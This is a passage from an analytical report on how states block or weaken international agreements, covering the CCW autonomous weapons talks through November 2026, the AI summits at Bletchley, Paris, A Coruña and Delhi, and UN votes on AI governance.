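Because the United States had left the pandemic talks, it could not object on the last night, and the remaining negotiators knew early that the agreement had to work without American money and drug companies. In the shipping talks, by contrast, the United States stayed and organised the opposition. The comparison does not prove that an early exit is better for the other countries, because the shipping framework would have charged American ship owners whether or not Washington supported it, while the pandemic agreement places no duties on countries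 that stay out. European governments had also resisted some of the poorer countries' demands in the pandemic talks, so the United States was never the only obstacle.

The negotiators succeeded partly by postponing the hardest question, which was how to share samples and vaccines. They left the detailed system to an annex, and the agreement could not open for signature until the Assembly had adopted that annex. Governments that had held out on this question before May 2025 could therefore do so again and delay the whole agreement.

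### When a shock hastens agreement

Governments started the pandemic talks because of Covid-19 but still did not finish them on time. They reached agreement faster after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. One required states to give prompt notice of an accident that might affect other countries, and the other dealt with emergency assistance.

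The fighting around Zaporizhzhia also made governments fear a nuclear accident, yet the NPT parties could not agree on two paragraphs about it. One difference is that the 1986 conventions created duties for future accidents and did not require the Soviet Union to sign a judgement on its handling of Chernobyl. Any paragraph on Zaporizhzhia concerned a plant that Russia was still occupying, and Russia rejected even wording that did not mention Russia by name.

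A shock can change the value of having no deal as well as the value of a deal. The blocker in the earlier example gets 4 from signing and 6 from refusing. If an accident makes it worry about another, the value of refusing may fall to 3, and it signs. But if the others also add a passage blaming it for the accident, the value of signing may fall to 2, and it still refuses. Negotiators who want to use a shock would do better to write rules for the next emergency and leave the question of fault to another body. Keeping fault out of the talks would be harder after an AI incident that governments could trace to one country's developers.

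The 1986 conventions were also modest. They did not set safety standards for reactors, and governments did not adopt a convention on nuclear safety until 1994. A shock may help governments conclude a narrow agreement while ministers are still paying attention, but it may do less for a long treaty that takes several years to negotiate.

### Dramatic failures and quiet successes

Journalists write more about conferences that collapse than about those that finish on time, and researchers often choose their cases from the same headlines. This can make disruptive tactics look more effective than they are. For example, a government might issue a last-minute ultimatum in 80 of 100 negotiations. If 16 of those 80 fail, and so do 4 of the other 20, the failure rate is 20% either way, so the ultimatums made no difference. But someone who studied only the 20 failures would find an ultimatum in 16 of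 them and might conclude that ultimatums cause negotiations to fail.

The complete list of NPT review conferences allows a partial check. In the first eight, from 1975 to 2010, the parties agreed on a review document four times. If each later conference also had an even chance, three failures in a row would happen one time in eight without any new cause. Wars do not always prevent agreement. In 1985, Iran and Iraq were at war and clashed at the conference over attacks on nuclear facilities, but the parties still adopted a document by consensus. The document recorded both views on nuclear testing where the parties disagreed. With only eleven conferences, nobody can separate the effect of a war from other changes between them.

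Many less publicized talks have succeeded. In June 2023 governments adopted a treaty on marine life in the high seas by consensus, after nearly two decades of discussion. In June 2024 the World Health Assembly extended the pandemic talks but adopted amendments to its existing health regulations by consensus, with the United States still taking part. Both texts covered subjects on which rich and poor countries had disagreed for years.

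A fairer test would cover every negotiation under a given rule over a fixed period. Researchers would record the objections and outside events before looking at the results, then compare failures with successes. They would also have to measure what the agreements contained, because a test of only whether governments adopted a text would count the shipping committee's outline of December 2026 as a success.

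## The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also succeeded, if adopting a text counts as success. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 21 November 2026, the parties to the CCW agreed by consensus to spend two years working out an international instrument. About 100 governments had wanted legally binding rules soon, but they got no commitment to them. No government vetoed the decision on the last night, but Russia had blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the other delegations knew for the rest of the week that it could block the outcome as well.

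### Ten years without negotiations

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in 2014. After three such meetings, their 2016 review conference created the expert group, which any party can join. The group first met in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. The first is that international humanitarian law, the body of law on conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons.

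International humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The governments in Geneva disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need their own rules.

In 2021 the expert group reportedly made significant progress towards such a measure, but Russia and other opponents stopped it from submitting a report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. At the review conference that December, 40 countries favoured new law, although China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct but found little support. The conference gave the expert group ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals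 and elaborate … possible measures", if there was money for the meetings. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for this result.

Two years later, Russia objected to the participation of observers and held up the parties' annual meeting by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. The delay took up more than one of the meeting's three scheduled days, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* reports that the parties then held the whole meeting informally, for the first time, and negotiated the outcome behind closed doors.

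That outcome was the mandate for "a set of elements of an instrument". Reaching Critical Will called it "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations without actually getting there". This was partly wrong, because the expert group did produce the elements over the next three years.

Russia raised the same objection to observers in 2024. By 2025, few delegations seemed willing to preside over the next review conference. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* described this reluctance as unsurprising after so many procedural disputes. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had the right to nominate a president, but the job eventually went to Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni.

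### What the draft required of humans

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026 and had 30 days of formal meetings to finish its work. In the second session of 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a working draft that he revised after each round of comments. The November 2024 version already described the weapons, set out several prohibitions and dealt with human responsibility, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. One prohibition covered weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

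"Context-appropriate" means that the amount of control needed depends on the circumstances. A system that shoots down missiles over the open sea may need less supervision than a drone that searches a town for vehicles. This flexibility made the phrase easier to accept but left governments to argue over what it required in a given case. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that they were still debating its meaning in September 2025. In the same session, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the text.

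Under the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft, states would refrain not only from using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but also from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them. States could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, and would have to destroy those afterwards.

The most important changes for AI concerned predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which are all harder to achieve when a weapon relies on machine learning. A predictable weapon behaves as its users expect, and a reliable one does so consistently. Traceability lets investigators reconstruct how a strike happened, and explainability lets people understand why the system chose its target. Early in 2026, some participants complained that the draft no longer included language on predictability, reliability and traceability, according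 to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

The draft report that in den Bosch circulated in July restored the language in a paragraph requiring all four qualities. It also prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. In its working paper for the last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes that law, argued that together the two provisions put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit cannot know whether an attack with it will be lawful.

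### The last expert session

The expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In den Bosch offered new wording for the description of the weapons on the Monday and circulated a revised report on the Thursday, according to the document list of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Delegations therefore saw the full revision only a day before the session ended.

By then the paragraph on the four technical qualities no longer mentioned any of them. The adopted report also left out references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of the weapons. It covered only humanitarian law, while the earlier text had covered all international law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria complained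 the following week that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

The narrower legal scope matters outside war because human rights law governs how police and border guards use force, and a text confined to humanitarian law does not address their use of autonomous weapons. Without the reference to ethics, it is also harder to argue for a ban on machines that target people, including those that could comply with the laws of war.

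After the cuts, the text still describes the weapons, restricts those that cannot comply with humanitarian law and requires human judgement and control. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting in September that the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. This requirement may serve some of the purpose of the deleted words, but it is vaguer, and a manufacturer would find it easier to claim compliance.

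The central phrase also seems to have changed. The Turkish delegate and in den Bosch both referred to "control and human judgment", whereas in the 2024 and 2025 drafts "human" came first and clearly applied to both nouns. A government could now argue that the control need not be human, although that would be a strained reading of a text about keeping people involved.

### Agreeing on words and disagreeing on their meaning

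On the last afternoon, in den Bosch read out the understandings behind paragraph 25, which sets out what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. He said that the description covers a weapon because of what it can do, and that the group had rejected wording based on its purpose or primary function. That wording might have let a state exempt a drone that can choose its own targets by classing it as a surveillance aircraft.

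He also explained an exception for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". The description excludes a weapon that strikes only a particular formation of tanks picked out by the people planning the attack. It covers a weapon set to attack any tanks it finds, because that weapon selects its targets itself.

A chair can read an interpretation into the record to settle a doubt about a paragraph without reopening it. But the interpretation carries less weight than the text, and a government can later say that it accepted only the text.

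Türkiye then put its own reservations on the same record. According to the UN transcript of the session, its delegate said that "must" in the text referred only to each state's existing obligations. She added that the references to control did not require constant human supervision, that states would not have to share source code or training data, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on those terms.

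States can join a consensus on a text and still disagree about its status. Austria and Türkiye accepted the same paragraphs that night, although Austria regarded them as the foundation of a treaty and Türkiye had just stated for the record that they were not.

In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene at 7.30 p.m. A meeting that stops the clock treats its deadline as not yet past, however late it runs. This explains why he dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, whereas Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue.

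### Competing plans for the next mandate

Governments set out their positions at the preparatory meeting the following week. Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would not resolve anything the experts had left open. Russia welcomed the report and promised to work constructively on a new mandate, but wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. Russia also called it counterproductive to discuss the subject in any other forum.

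In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a new treaty attached to the CCW) before the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee in November, circulated his own draft mandate on 23 October. He kept the goal of a protocol but moved the deadline to 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in each year. This gave negotiators 30 days over two years, only five more than the seven countries had proposed for one year.

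Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, expected fierce opposition from the United States and Russia. Both had said they preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he reports the rival proposals in detail. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, wanted a one-year deadline and said states should reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol.

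The demand was risky because the CCW decides by consensus and the expert group's mandate was about to expire. If the parties agreed on nothing, the CCW would have no group working on autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty had to decide whether to accept a weaker mandate than they wanted rather than have none, and Russia had to decide whether to accept a stronger one.

### What 163 votes were worth

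On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. All but North Korea are parties to the CCW, and any of those four could have blocked a decision in Geneva three weeks later.

Support fell only slightly as the wording became more demanding. According to Stop Killer Robots, 161 states backed a 2024 resolution urging the expert group to finish its work quickly, and 156 backed a 2025 resolution asking the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

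A vote in New York has few consequences for a government, however, and the resolution left open whether the instrument should be binding. Other counts of support for negotiations were much lower. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate. By early September, 76 states had said they were ready, 70 of them CCW parties. News agencies reported in November that about 100 countries supported binding rules.

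The difference would matter even if the CCW could vote. The 70 parties made up 55% of the 128 members, enough for a simple majority but short of the 86 needed for two thirds. Treaty advocates could be sure of a two-thirds majority only if most of the 100 countries were parties to the CCW and voted in line with their statements. The consensus rule was the main obstacle in November, but declared support for negotiations was also smaller than the vote in New York suggests.

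### The conference of 16 to 21 November

On Monday, 16 November, Thöni opened the conference, and Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that afternoon. The observers included the European Union and civil society organisations, according to Head Topics. Head Topics uses AI to help rewrite agency reports, in this case one by Agence France-Presse (AFP), so details found only there are less certain than the rest.

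Without an agreed procedure, delegations spent much of Tuesday to Thursday in informal meetings behind closed doors. The conference also cancelled some formal sessions because of the objections. Discussions ran late into the evenings, and delegations spent most of the few public sessions arguing over process and the wording of paragraphs.

On Friday, 20 November, Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments. As the 6 p.m. deadline approached, Russian and American delegates gathered around Thöni. The Straits Times quoted one diplomat who saw positions converging and another who called them "very, very entrenched". After the deadline, technicians needed the main hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship, so the delegates moved to a smaller room upstairs and continued in private. Before midnight, during what was supposed to be a short break, many of them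 stood packed around the Russian representative.

Diplomats argued for hours over a few words. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, according to an AFP report carried by Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* puts the end at nearly 4.45 a.m.

The dispute over observers used up time, as it had in 2023 and 2024, and moved the bargaining into closed meetings. This might have made compromise easier, according to Putnam's argument about publicity. But it also made obstruction less risky, since campaigners and journalists could not see who objected to what.

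The procedural disagreements also kept the conference from carrying out its intended review of how well states were complying with the convention's existing rules, including those on mines and incendiary weapons. Reports on autonomous weapons mostly omitted this. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, regretted that the review had not happened at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties, according to Anews.

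### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The mandate became weaker at each stage, though not always in the same respect.

| Version | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, October | Negotiate for 25 days in 2027 | Draft protocol |
| Schialer, 23 October | Negotiate for 30 days over 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol |
| Draft on the last night | Negotiate, mainly to codify existing law | Framework protocol, with further rules "where appropriate" |
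| Adopted on 21 November | Elaborate over two years | Instrument, with its legal nature still to be decided |

The entry for the last night relies on Head Topics' version of the AFP report. But Reuters also saw a draft and quoted the same phrase from it, that states would "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". Reuters called the proposal non-binding, which does not fit well with a framework protocol. The two agencies may have seen different versions, or Reuters may have meant that any rules going beyond existing law would come later.

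That draft would have promised a binding protocol, but one that mainly restated humanitarian law and so added few duties to those states already have. The adopted mandate instead requires the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Supporters of new rules therefore lost the commitment to a protocol, but they also avoided one that mainly repeated existing law.

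The word that replaced "negotiate" appears in English as both "elaborate" and "develop". Thöni and Nakamitsu used forms of "elaborate" when they presented the result. "Develop" comes from Yeni Şafak's report of what Thöni told RTS, a French-language Swiss broadcaster. The French verb *élaborer* can mean either, so the two English verbs probably stand for the same word.

A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a binding treaty. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, and the Assembly adopted the treaty five years later. The CCW's 2021 mandate also contained the word "elaborate", but applied it to "possible measures", and no negotiation followed.

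The wording of the group's mandate has changed more in its object than in its verb. The parties asked the group for "possible measures" in 2021, for "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and for an instrument in 2026. With each request they took a small step towards a treaty but postponed deciding whether the result would be legally binding.

### Did one delegation block, or several?

Most accounts of the last week single out Russia. An unnamed diplomat told AFP, in Head Topics' version, that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. AFP's own report attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. In *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by the *Los Angeles Times*, advocacy groups blamed the obstruction largely on Russia. Russia's public conduct fits these accounts, from the agenda on Monday to the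 amendments on Friday.

Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, disagreed. "Nobody's innocent", he told journalists, and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. Brazil was one of the seven countries asking for negotiations, so he had no obvious reason to excuse the Russians.

The record before November supports him. The United States joined Russia in weakening the experts' report in September. In October both voted against negotiations, as did Israel and Belarus. Türkiye had said the elements should not lead to a binding treaty. India was among the four states that Human Rights Watch blamed in 2021.

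The two claims can both be true, because the governments that wanted the talks to produce less were not necessarily the ones that objected that night. A government that dislikes a proposal has no reason to object if it expects another government to do so first, which Russia may have hoped would happen at the 2022 nuclear review.

How much Russia's opposition mattered depends on what the other opponents would have done without it. As an invented example, if Russia had accepted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, the United States, Israel and Belarus might each have had a 30% chance of blocking it. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would have objected is about two in three. Removing the only visible objector may therefore not produce consensus, even if each remaining opponent would probably have stayed silent.

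There is some evidence against this for the United States, since diplomats described its delegates, unlike the Russians, as looking for acceptable wording. But the United States may still have wanted wording that committed it to nothing. It got a mandate without the word "negotiate", while Russia took most of the blame. Because the meetings were closed, outsiders cannot tell which delegation asked for that change.

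### AI in current wars

Governments negotiated while armies were using AI to help find and attack targets. Reuters reported that AI-assisted weapons had already appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported that in den Bosch had called progress on rules urgent in March, as the talks entered their crucial phase.

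It is less clear how many of these weapons are autonomous in the sense used in Geneva. If software suggests a target and a soldier approves the strike, the weapon falls outside the definition. So does a drone whose operator makes every decision about force. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI. Anews notes that public information often does not show how much humans were involved in a particular attack. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own had been deployed in some conflicts, but not widely.

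This makes AI-assisted targeting an unusual kind of outside shock. Chernobyl was a single event that nobody could deny, whereas the use of AI in war has spread gradually, and the militaries that know most about it have reasons to keep the details secret. Supporters of a treaty could point to a growing danger, but not to an accident that every delegation accepted as proof of it.

The wars also gave some governments more to lose from an agreement, because a state that is using AI-assisted weapons, or expects to face them, gives up more by accepting limits than one that is still planning them. At the September meeting, Russia argued that autonomous weapons had big advantages, including for compliance with humanitarian law. The fighting in Ukraine may have strengthened Russia's resistance, but Russia had already blocked the expert group's report in 2021, before its full-scale invasion began.

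The spread of the technology creates a similar conflict of motives. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain weapons that target people. That threatens the major military powers too, so they have a reason to want some rules. But they could try to keep the weapons from such groups through export controls and policing without limiting their own forces.

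### The case for the result and the case against it

Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. She mainly argued that the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed". Thöni stressed that, after more than ten years, the parties had agreed to produce an international instrument within two years. A diplomat quoted by AFP regretted the obstacles the military powers had imposed but took comfort in the short mandate. Another, from a country that wants new law, thought the outcome could have been much worse.

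They can point to a real gain since 2023. The expert group starts with an agreed text, including a description of the weapons, and both Russia and the United States have accepted it. Whatever the group writes will also come from a body that includes the main military powers, which is the usual argument for consensus.

The critics compare the result with what most governments had asked for. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty, but the parties ended the year without agreeing to negotiate one. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots criticized a "watered-down mandate", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the agreement did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issue, complained that states had decided to keep talking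 for a fourteenth year while the weapons were already enabling atrocities.

Løvold made a different criticism on the last night. To him, the draft looked designed to keep the talks inside a consensus process for years. While the CCW has a mandate, hesitant governments can oppose work elsewhere by saying that the CCW is already dealing with the matter. Russia's insistence in September that other forums would be counterproductive gives his view some support. A wish to keep the talks in the CCW may also explain why Russia accepted a mandate that it could have blocked. If the week had ended without one, other governments would have had a stronger reason to write a treaty without Russia.

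The two-year delay will have been worth accepting if the group uses it to write specific rules on predictability and human control, which governments could adopt in Geneva or use in another forum. If the group instead spends the time on the words cut in September, the delay will mainly have helped the states developing the weapons.

The group must also recommend by consensus whether the instrument should be binding, so a government that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can object to "protocol" in 2028.

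## AI declarations, UN resolutions and treaties under other decision rules

Outside the CCW, governments have negotiated most of their agreements on AI under rules that give no single state a veto. Some governments still objected late, by refusing to sign, calling for a vote, looking for allies or asking for a clause that would exempt them. These cases show what the other participants lose when a state objects but cannot block the text.

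### Bletchley and Paris

The British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, as did the European Union. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to study the risks together and meet again. The declaration created no duties. The hosts had also kept the guest list short and released the text on the opening day, so no country could hold out for changes at the end of the summit.

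France and India co-hosted the Paris summit of February 2025, which drew participants from over 100 countries. Its statement also covered more topics, including access to AI for poorer countries, energy use, market concentration and jobs, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that 60 countries signed, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counted 61 countries and regional blocs.

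By the closing day it was probably too late to change the text. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every EU member had approved the Union's endorsement by the evening of 6 February, five days earlier. If the French had reopened the statement to win over the United States, they would have had to send it back to governments that had already agreed to it. Under open signature, they could publish it unchanged without two countries' signatures.

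Vice President JD Vance gave the American reasons in a speech to the summit rather than in comments on particular paragraphs. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and that nobody should turn American AI into a tool for censorship (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). CSIS adds that the Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity.

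The British government said it agreed with much of the statement. But a spokesman quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Five months later, a minister repeated both reasons almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025).

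The two governments refused for different reasons. If CSIS is right, Washington saw too much international governance in the text, whereas London wanted clearer passages on governance and stronger ones on security. An amendment that satisfied one could have put off the other, and under a consensus rule the hosts would have needed both.

Some observers doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC it was hard to tell what the government disagreed with. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a non-profit, wondered whether the government was trying to stay on good terms with President Trump and American investors. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. The complaint about security also fits poorly with the text's scope, because the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial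 Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) applied only to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits. The complaint still has some basis, since civil systems can threaten national security, for instance by helping people carry out cyberattacks.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Clark (2025) says that Britain negotiated over the text but could not agree to all of it. She adds that Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on work. A government can choose which agreements to sign when the host offers several separate texts. In Geneva, where no part is agreed until the whole text is, the same doubts about one part would have put the whole agreement at risk.

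The United States, home to the leading AI companies, and the United Kingdom, which had started the summits, did not sign the statement. Their refusal neither blocked it nor changed its wording, but the wording also disappointed some safety advocates. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said it failed to build on the safety commitments of the previous summits.

### Fewer signatures for a military text

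The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits in 2023 on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The third was in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed the outcome document on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. Between 50 and just over 60 countries endorsed the outcome document at each of the first two summits.

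*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) is more detailed than its predecessors. It recommends that governments keep records that allow investigators to reconstruct decisions, test each system for its intended uses, and consider naming a national official for responsible military AI. It also recommends that software that advises commanders "support, not replace" human judgement, and that governments prepare for advances that outpace their methods of checking a system, including artificial general intelligence. Many of these recommendations have an escape clause, such as "where appropriate" or "where consistent with national security", and none is binding.

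Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed the quarrel between the United States and its European allies, which made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. The Dutch minister's "prisoner's dilemma" is a third explanation. Because all three factors changed between 2024 and 2026, it is impossible to tell from the fall in signatures how much the more detailed text contributed to it.

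Neither the United States nor China signed. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) says this was the first time neither had done so, since both endorsed the 2023 document and the United States endorsed the 2024 one. Reuters says China endorsed neither earlier document, but news reports from The Hague in 2023 listed China among the endorsers, so RSIS is probably right.

Governments that would not sign may also have influenced what went into the text. An expert commission set up by the organisers had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It had also proposed a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS found none of the three in the final document. It was not surprised, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals and few governments want to pay for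 new institutions. Nobody at A Coruña could veto a paragraph on nuclear weapons, but drafters who want many signatories have a reason to leave out anything that would stop governments from signing.

A state that refuses to sign a declaration can still join later if the text stays open for signature. Forty states had endorsed the document by late February 2026, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. The nuclear-armed states on the list are France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan. Poland and the three Baltic states are not on it, though Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, are. Ten states signed late, which they could not have done if the text had been lost on the last night of a conference.

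### Broad agreement in Delhi

Two weeks after A Coruña, India hosted the next general AI summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that observers expected the summit's declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday, and that both the United States and China endorsed it. The United Kingdom also endorsed it.

News reports disagree about how many countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and international organisations, while Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) gives 86 countries. The figures match if two of the 88 were organisations, in which case headlines that announced "88 countries" were slightly wrong. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit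 2026*, names the European Union among the endorsers. More governments joined after the summit, according to *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a notice from NeGD, an Indian government agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

The declaration had more support than any earlier summit text, but it required very little of its signatories. Its seven themes include access to AI, economic growth, science and trustworthy systems. Dawn found that it contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and reported criticism that it was too generic to protect the public. Vikaspedia's summary lists respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's principles. A government could therefore sign it and still oppose international rules on AI. The United States signed, and its delegation told the summit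 that it rejected global governance of AI.

It is unclear whether the Indian hosts weakened the text to get the American signature. They may have wanted a declaration about development and investment from the start, as many attending countries did. If so, Washington had little to object to and the hosts had no concession to make.

### Elections and the summit signatures

The change of president could explain the American record up to Paris, but not the Trump administration's later decision to sign in Delhi. The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley declaration, and the Trump administration refused the Paris one about three weeks after taking office. Worldcrunch called the Paris text the first international document drafted since Trump's return.

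The American decisions of February 2026 allow a better comparison, because one government made them all in just over two weeks. It declined to sign in A Coruña on the 5th, voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on the 12th and endorsed the Delhi declaration by the 21st. The A Coruña document concerned American armed forces and the panel gave the UN a role in AI, while the Delhi declaration did neither. The administration may also have cared about relations with India. Three decisions are too few to separate these explanations, but they suggest that the administration objected more to particular kinds of commitment than to signing as such.

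Britain changed government between the Bletchley and Paris summits. The Conservatives were in power when Britain hosted the 2023 summit, where France agreed to hold a later one, and Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024. BusinessCloud argues that Labour then dropped its predecessor's caution and put AI at the centre of its plans for growth. That would explain refusing to sign a text that contained too much about safety, but the government's stated objection was that it contained too little about security. Labour had also been in office for seven months and had taken part in the negotiations. Unlike the Reagan administration over the Law of the Sea, it was not reversing an earlier government's concessions. A year later, it endorsed the texts from both the A Coruña and Delhi summits.

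If RSIS is right about the 2023 document, China endorsed the first REAIM text on military AI and refused the next two, all under Xi Jinping. An election may help explain when Washington became more hostile to joint declarations, but governments also accept and refuse texts for reasons unrelated to who won the last election. These cases do not directly test the models of elections, which predict what governments do before an election, not after one.

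### Russia's amendment to the Pact for the Future

In the UN General Assembly, a state that objects late can force the others to vote. The Pact for the Future of September 2024 had an annex, the Global Digital Compact, with plans for a UN scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) reports that states broke the silence procedure several times in the weeks before the summit. ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reports that the outcome was so uncertain on the morning of the summit that Secretary-General António Guterres had three speeches ready, for approval, rejection or an unclear result.

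Russia's late amendment stated that the UN "shall not intervene" in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, according to *Vote by UN General Assembly on motion for no action* (Ultes, 2024). The wording closely follows a sentence in the UN Charter, so even governments that disliked the amendment might have found it awkward to vote against it.

The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. A no-action motion is procedural, and if it passes, the amendment never comes to a vote. The Assembly approved the motion, with only seven votes against. Mwangi and colleagues describe this as a vote against the amendment, but the meeting record in United Nations (2024) shows that the vote was on the motion. A government could support the motion without taking a position on non-intervention.

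The motion also protected the negotiated text as a whole. Mexico's representative, who seconded it, said that nobody had raised the amendment during the negotiations, and that Mexico had also wanted changes on its own priorities but had held back. If Russia had obtained a vote on its paragraph, other delegations would have had a reason to ask for votes on their own changes. Burhan Gafoor gave the same reason for refusing to reopen the cybersecurity report in 2025, but he needed every delegation to accept his refusal, whereas the motion's supporters needed only a majority.

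It helped that the African Group made the motion to set aside Russia's amendment, because this made it hard for Russia to keep arguing that the amendment would protect developing countries from Western pressure.

The Assembly then adopted the pact without a vote. TASS reported that Russia distanced itself from both the pact and the digital compact, and Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024) quoted Russia's deputy foreign minister saying the documents imposed no obligations on the country. Russia's stance made little difference because the pact is not legally binding, and Russia could have disregarded it even after joining the consensus.

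### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

The Assembly took another eleven months to work out the plans for AI. On 26 August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts write an annual report on existing research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The resolution limited the panel to non-military AI and barred it from prescribing policies. It scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

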